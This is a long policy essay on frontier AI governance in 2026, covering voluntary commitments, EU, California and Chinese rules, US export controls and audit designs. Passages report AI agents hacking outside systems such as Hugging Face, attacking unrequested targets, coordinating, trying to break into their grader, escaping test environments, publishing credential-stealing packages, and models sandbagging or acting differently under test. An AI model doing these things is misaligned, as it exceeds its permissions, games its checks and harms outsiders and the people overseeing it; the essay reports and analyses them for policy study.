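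In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Two of the signatories, Zuckerberg and Amodei, described it as a start, and the text allows that laws or regulations may eventually follow. David Sacks, by contrast, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

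### How well companies have kept earlier promises

The accord is too new to judge by its results, but the commitments of 2023 are old enough to assess. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them at the White House in July 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have their models tested before release and to protect the model weights from theft.

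*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide based on the eight commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers could only score what companies had revealed, so some companies that scored zero may have had good security measures they kept secret. But the public can't distinguish a company that quietly keeps its promise from one that ignores it, which is a serious weakness in a system that depends on reputation.

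The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asks independent experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received the best overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI and the grades involve a lot of judgement, so the ranking is more informative than the exact marks. Both assessments put OpenAI at or near the top.

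### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a large group of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to break into the "grader", the program that scored their work. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that by early August, OpenAI was publicly explaining how the agents had coordinated.

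Nobody was hurt in the incident, and the economic damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he doesn't present the incident as one company's failure. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from what should have been test environments. Meta has disclosed a testing incident of its own.

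These incidents are hard for safety frameworks to handle because most of the safeguards apply to the release of a finished model. Classifiers that block a customer's dangerous request do little to stop an agent that starts an attack by itself during a test. Under these frameworks, testing is supposed to reveal dangerous skills, but here the tests gave models the chance to use those skills on outsiders.

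The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the hacking began. Duball adds that, according to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives wanted to speed up the testing of models, and the tests then went ahead without the proper security checks. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's employees had the knowledge that gives developers their great advantage over regulators, but the people with the power to act on it wanted to move quickly.

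Self-regulation looks better in the aftermath. OpenAI published an account of the incident, other developers disclosed their own, and the accord's first layer now covers models that hack into systems. An industry can learn this way as long as its accidents stay small. OpenAI also faces a class action in San Francisco. According to Duball, the suit alleges that the company broke a California law against unauthorised access to computers and cannot use its agents' autonomy as an excuse.

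OpenAI scored highest for keeping its 2023 commitments but had the most alarming incident of 2026. Public promises and published documents are evidently a poor guide to whether a company's controls will work under pressure.

### A warning from the chemical industry

Other industries have tried to restore public trust by regulating themselves after an accident. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and openness towards their neighbours.

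King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked by comparing the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for plant size and the kind of chemicals made. Members did not clean up faster than other companies, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while other members do the work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

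The comparison is imperfect because the chemical industry had many more companies than frontier AI does, so a careless member could hide more easily. AI developers also have to compete for safety-minded recruits. But AI developers' claims are harder to check. The economists could check the chemical companies' claims only because a 1986 federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions in a standard form, and no comparable public record exists of how often AI agents escape from their test environments. The accord provides for outside auditors, which early Responsible Care did not require, but it has no more penalties than Responsible Care had.

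### When developers have held back

Developers have also sometimes slowed their own work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (making sure that a model behaves as its developer intends). No incident had forced the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It is also trying out a deployment lag, in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI.

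These choices are expensive for a company preparing to sell shares, and they are hard to explain as publicity alone. In February, Anthropic argued that it could not promise to slow down by itself. Its decision to do so nine months later is compatible with that position, because it chose the length of the delay and can end it whenever a competitor gets too close. The effect may be small. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

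Restraint may do more good if it spreads, and Anthropic's history offers the best evidence that it can. Anthropic's rivals soon followed it in adopting safety frameworks, and some companies have since built classifiers for biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union then used the voluntary frameworks as a model for laws requiring frontier developers to publish their own. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, may be spreading in a similar way. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and later that month the accord provided for outside evaluators.

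The practices that have spread so far cost relatively little. Anthropic describes the cost of its biological safeguards as reasonable, and publishing a framework costs even less. The promise to pause, which could have put a company behind its competitors, did not become an industry standard, and the company that made it eventually abandoned it.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree on a delay, even though none would lose its place if they all waited six weeks. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products looks very much like one, because customers would get weaker models for longer and perhaps pay more for them. Companies that lose such a case can owe their customers three times the damage.

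Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous. Judges have some reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because companies that meet to discuss safety may find that they all prefer weaker safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls.

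A developer that delays its own model, as Anthropic did, does not break antitrust law, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Companies can usually defend shared methods for testing models too, since common technical standards can help customers. The legal risk rises sharply when companies discuss how fast each will train its models or when each will release them. The accord's signatories may come close to such discussions, because they agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. A president's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law.

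Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

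The subscribers will need to prove an agreement. Courts have held that it is not enough for competitors to behave alike, and several executives can call for caution because they share a worry. But even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers nervous about joint safety work. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss. Guidance could protect talks about testing methods, but probably not a joint decision to stop training, which is the kind of restraint a developer finds hardest to keep up alone. A law that slowed every developer would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement among themselves.

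## Limits that governments already impose

No government has yet set a legal limit on how capable an AI model can be. The European Union, California and New York mainly require frontier developers to manage risks and report on them, while China controls which AI products the public may use. The strongest limits of 2026 came from American officials, who held back several models without a law written for that purpose.

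| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Who enforces it | Can it keep a model from the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | Yes, the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for large companies | Publish and follow a safety framework, report certain incidents, summarise the risks of internal use | Attorney general | No |
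| China's rules on generative AI | Companies that offer AI services to the public | Pass a security assessment and register | Government regulators | Yes, regulators can withhold approval |

### What Europe requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must test such models, partly by attacking them as a hostile user would, and reduce the risks they find. A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act sets no maximum score for capability, so a developer with good enough safeguards can sell a model of any ability.

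Developers also have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, shows a large gap in this duty. Lawmakers first wrote the Act for AI systems with a particular purpose. They added the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but never adapted the definition of a serious incident. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects. OpenAI's agents damaged nothing physical when they hacked Hugging Face, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the hack.

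Serious cybersecurity breaches also count under the Commission's guidelines, which don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but it did not report one in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details.

It is also uncertain how far the Act covers models that a developer has not put on the European market. In the Hugging Face incident, an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, also took part, and LawAI considers their involvement the more natural reason for the Act to apply. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident to European regulators.

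### California and New York

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published safety framework until the developer changes it, and a developer that doesn't risks the penalty of up to $1 million. But the law sets no minimum standard for what the framework contains. The developer of the flaw-finding model could therefore comply by publishing and following a framework that allows release at any level of skill.

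The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but LawAI points out that three of them require physical harm or enormous damage. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury, for example, and an incident in the catastrophic risk category has to involve 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard for a developer to judge. A developer would often have no duty to report that a foreign government had stolen its model, or that an agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company.

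A developer that has to report need only give a "short and plain" description, and SB 53 does not let the office demand a technical investigation. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law lets developers decide how thorough those assessments are, so a company that looks less carefully has less to disclose. After the Hugging Face incident, a state executive order told California officials to recommend a broader definition that would cover agents escaping human control.

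New York's RAISE Act also relies heavily on disclosure. Disclosure laws do not cap capability, since a developer can report everything the law requires and then build a stronger model. But they can give outsiders the evidence to check companies' claims, as emissions reports did in the chemical industry.

### Can the federal government override the states?

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on pre-empting state AI laws, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes his June 2026 order on advanced AI as building on the December order. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Congress has to pass a statute that displaces it, or a court has to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.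 In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that a model is the same product in every state, so fifty sets of rules would raise costs without making anyone safer. A large state can also set policy for people who can't vote there. If California made developers slow their research, users in Texas would wait longer for better models too.

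Opponents answer that Congress has not passed its own frontier AI law, so pre-emption now would remove the states' rules without replacing them. That is a strong objection to a bare ban on state laws, but a much weaker one to a federal law with serious duties. Complying with several states' rules is also fairly easy while those rules mostly require similar disclosures. If California adopted SB 27, its proposed limit on research computing, compliance would become harder and the argument for one national rule would be stronger.

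### How registration became licensing in China

In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms with the state. In 2023 it required AI services for the public to pass a security assessment and register before launch. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes the system as light at first. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values", which turned registration into a licence.

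Loesel works for a free-market think tank and was arguing against government review of American models, so he had a reason to stress the political control. Even so, the Chinese case shows that officials can turn a simple filing requirement into a veto if a company has to wait for them to accept the filing. The veto covers products and what they may say, not capability. A Chinese developer whose model fails the political test may be able to fix the problem by making it refuse more questions, without making it less capable. And because the rules apply to public services, a company can still build something stronger for its own staff.

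### The executive order of 2 June

Early in his second term, President Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring frontier AI developers to share safety test results with the government. His administration became more cautious in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit software flaws by itself. Officials argued for weeks over how restrictive a new testing programme should be and whether to make it mandatory.

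The US government settled on a voluntary system. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. It also directs them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, decides which models qualify.

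The threshold concerns what a model can do, so it is closer to a capability cap than the FLOP thresholds in Europe and California are. But a developer whose model crosses it doesn't have to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, or work with officials to choose those partners. Both steps are voluntary. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

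Officials finished the framework by the early August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but Fortune reported that they did not plan to publish it. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models to do badly on tests they had seen, and hostile governments could learn which skills worry American officials most. The reasons for withholding the rules for choosing trusted partners are less clear, and without those rules outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally.

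### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On Friday 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both have the same underlying capabilities, but Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with more safeguards. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those inside the United States or employed by Anthropic, could have access to either model. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

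The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides. According to David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could help produce a working cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

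Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public models to find. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't say who was right. But the dispute shows how hard it is to regulate a skill that both defenders and attackers use.

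Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials inform a company that it needs a licence because its exports might help foreign military intelligence. An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but has never sent one this broad.

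Both grounds were doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The military intelligence regulation applies only to certain countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered citizens of every foreign country, including close allies.

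Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, that foreign companies could use the model's answers to train a copy (distillation), so giving them access would amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code from it. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, argues that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself count as controlled technology, but that this would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.

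The department lifted the control in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. One of Anthropic's customers had sued a week earlier, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but negotiation ended the control.

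Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign teams of its researchers to work on the government's concerns. The executive order had made early testing voluntary, but 18 days of export controls gave Anthropic a strong reason to agree to it. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and Bove notes that investors would have worried about a government that could switch off its products.

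### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were under restriction, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

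This limit had no legal force. OpenAI agreed to a request and called its cooperation voluntary, but told the public that such a process should not become "the long-term default", Cybersecurity Dive reports. The company was still under pressure, because officials had just shown that they could take a competitor's best product off the market within hours, after the competitor had refused a request.

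The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

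The denial is correct about the law, since the June order rules out mandatory approval, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened. At the government's request, OpenAI held back a finished product it wanted to sell, and released it widely only after officials had finished their tests.

The delay may have given companies time to repair software flaws, but it did not make OpenAI's own tests safe. The Hugging Face incident was already under way when GPT-5.6 went on general release.

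### Who chooses the first users?

Later in July, CNBC reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models before general release. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these early users themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the CNBC story, cites two people familiar with the matter. One of them expected future launches to need explicit government approval of each partner. The White House again replied that it doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

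Officials planned to make these choices through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws. The June order provides for a clearinghouse, but its job is to coordinate the search for flaws and distribute repairs. The order also lets developers "collaborate" with the government in choosing trusted partners, but it does not give officials the final decision. If the CNBC report is accurate, the administration was using a voluntary programme as if it were a licence.

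The practice apparently continued into the winter. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or say what the government objected to, so outsiders can't judge whether the decisions were sound.

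### A pause on codebreaking

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. According to VandeHei, Google had also told the government of similar but less extensive progress. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. Nobody has reported a legal order behind the request.

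In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

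The reported request would limit a single capability, and developers could keep improving their models at everything else. That makes it far less burdensome than a general cap, but also easier to defeat by accident. The researchers found the weaknesses by testing what their models could do. If they stopped testing, the models would be just as good at mathematics, and their developers would know less about the danger. Later models might get better at breaking codes simply because they were better at mathematics. A pause can't remove that skill, but it can stop people from using a model to look for new attacks, which may be all the NSA wanted.

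### Who limits the officials?

Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that government power over AI developers has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to punish or control expression, and a developer makes many choices about what its model will output. Loesel explains how officials could come to influence those choices. An administration might first ask a developer to show that its model won't help build cyber weapons. A later one could ask why the model's answers conflict with federal policy, and the developer would find it hard to refuse if it needed approval to sell anything.

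Anthropic's other dispute with the government gives grounds for this fear. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company as a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to LawAI, a federal judge in California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. In a separate case, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under another law, although the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. In LawAI's view, the judges defined a supply chain risk so broadly that almost any deliberate design choice could qualify. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

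When the export controls arrived three months later, many people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic again. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the occasion to celebrate having thrown it out of the Pentagon. But the request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were at least partly worried about the models themselves, since OpenAI had to wait despite being on better terms with the administration.

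Defenders of the government's actions answer that some threats can't wait for Congress. If a model can help build cyber weapons, a hostile intelligence service could use it within hours, and a public hearing would tell that service where to look. Mayer Brown accepts that the government had factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the ban reached so many foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. VandeHei regards the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and respond to an encryption crisis. He calls its handling of the cryptography findings smart and proactive.

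These are good arguments for letting officials act quickly and keep some evidence secret, but not for letting them decide by themselves what counts as too dangerous, how long a ban lasts and which companies it covers. Congress could allow an emergency order that expires after a few weeks unless a judge, who can see classified evidence in private, agrees to extend it.

Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had called for this power, with protection against political favouritism, only days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure if the federal government is going to decide which models can be available. A capability cap would need such protections even more, because officials could use it to stop a company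 from building a model as well as from selling it.

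## Dividing the work between government, industry and auditors

A government that shares the work of regulating AI with industry and auditors has to decide which tasks to delegate and how to supervise the people who do them.

| Design | Who writes the rules? | Who checks? | Who pays the checker? | Who can punish a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's code of practice | Legislators set the duties, experts draft the details and developers write their own frameworks | The Commission's AI Office and outside evaluators | Taxpayers pay the office, developers pay the evaluators | The Commission |
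| Regulatory markets | The government sets goals and licensed auditors choose the tests | Competing private auditors | The developer | The government |
| California's SB 813 | The state sets criteria for auditors, who propose their own methods | An approved auditor, if the developer hires one | The developer | Nobody, under this law |
| Industry body under a public agency | The body, with the agency's approval | The body's staff or outside auditors | All members, through fees | The body and the agency |
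| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic and the evaluators, by agreement | The evaluators | Anthropic, or the evaluator's donors | Nobody |

### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act requires frontier developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests the developer of the flaw-finding model should run or what score should cause concern. The details are in the voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission approved the code in August 2025.

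A developer that signs the code promises to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test its models and report the results to the AI Office. It also has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it obeys the Act. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

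This improves on a purely voluntary framework because a company can't escape its legal duties by rewriting its own policy. Experts can also update the code without waiting for legislators to amend the Act. The weakness is that each developer still proposes its own limit on acceptable risk. If one company would release the flaw-finding model and another would hold it back, the AI Office needs enough expertise to judge both decisions.

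### Licensed private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" as a way for governments to regulate AI without matching the developers' expertise. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum chance that an amateur could use the flaw-finding model to break into a hospital. Private auditors apply for licences by showing how they would test for that result. Every developer has to hire a licensed auditor, and the government takes away an auditor's licence if its tests turn out to be poor. Competition for business gives auditors a reason to invent faster and cheaper tests, but also a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing the licence has to outweigh the incentive to be lenient.

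Hadfield and Freedman expect some demand for audits even where the law doesn't require them. A developer that was sued could cite a licensed audit as evidence of care, and under an Ohio bill courts would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Insurers could charge audited developers less, and large customers could refuse to buy from unaudited ones.

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Thomas (2026) objects that a government can't tell whether the auditors' results are valid without running its own tests, which would repeat their work. Results are easier to judge when accidents are common. Officials can count road deaths every year, but a strict AI auditor and a careless one might both go ten years without a catastrophe.

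California has enacted a partial version of this design. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and Freedman's organisation, Fathom, sponsored it, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Under the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, a state agency designates auditors as "independent verification organizations" after considering their staff, methods and conflicts of interest. The agency also writes procedures for suspending or removing them. Developers may pay auditors market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

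Developers don't have to hire these auditors, and those that do get only a modest reward, because a court may treat the audit as relevant but not as conclusive. Amendments in August removed a state commission on AI standards and instructions for the state to develop minimum standards. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill as premature. The bill was easy for developers to support because it obliged them to do nothing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported it and also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

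Nine days after signing SB 813, while AI agents' attacks on other companies were in the news, Newsom moved the deadline for the auditor criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. His order, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), also asked for advice on stationing auditors inside AI companies. The resulting report came out in November, and its recommendations would supply most of what SB 813 lacks. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state write baseline standards, require independent testing at every stage from training to release, and have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on the report.

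These recommendations are not yet law, and Newsom is about to leave office. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another order so agencies could prepare for bills that had not yet passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on standards, independent verification and shutdown powers.

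### An industry body with legal powers

Thomas proposes that developers write the rules together, under a public agency that can overrule them. American finance has worked this way since the 1930s. Every US brokerage firm has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects them, fines them and can permanently ban them from the industry. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's major rules and has 60 days to reverse minor ones. A firm can appeal a punishment to the SEC and then to the courts. Fees from the whole industry pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, so no firm chooses its own inspector.

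For AI, Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above a certain size to join an industry body. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum, which all the major developers except xAI have already joined. Suppose the body set a threshold for skill at finding software flaws. A developer whose model exceeded that threshold would have to run further tests and, if the results were poor, fix the model or hold it back. If the developer released it anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. The agency could step in if the body did nothing.

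Compulsory membership would solve two problems that defeat voluntary agreements. No developer could gain an advantage by staying out, and a statute would let companies agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law. The body could also match industry salaries, which government agencies usually can't.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. FINRA's predecessor had not stopped them, and the SEC responded by demanding more outsiders on its board. Both FINRA and the SEC also missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, although his firm was a FINRA member. The arrangement has lasted because the SEC can reform FINRA after a scandal, and because a firm that loses its FINRA membership loses its business.

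Congress could give an AI body both of those features, but not 3,000 members. Thomas expects about a dozen, each with a seat on the board alongside independent directors. He argues, correctly, that a small group is easier for the agency to watch. But few other members would notice if FINRA expelled a small broker, whereas an AI body might have to suspend the main product of a company on its own board. Some of the other companies would have a reason to be harsh because they compete with that company, and some would have a reason to be lenient because they have a similar model, so the independent directors would need to outnumber the company directors.

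### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model also reveal little about how a company monitors its own agents, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but the incident supports its case.

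Anthropic has given outside evaluators the most access. In October it gave a workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. However, Anthropic can remove some confidential evidence from what METR publishes.

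METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe some of the missing evidence, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

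METR has also criticised Anthropic. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

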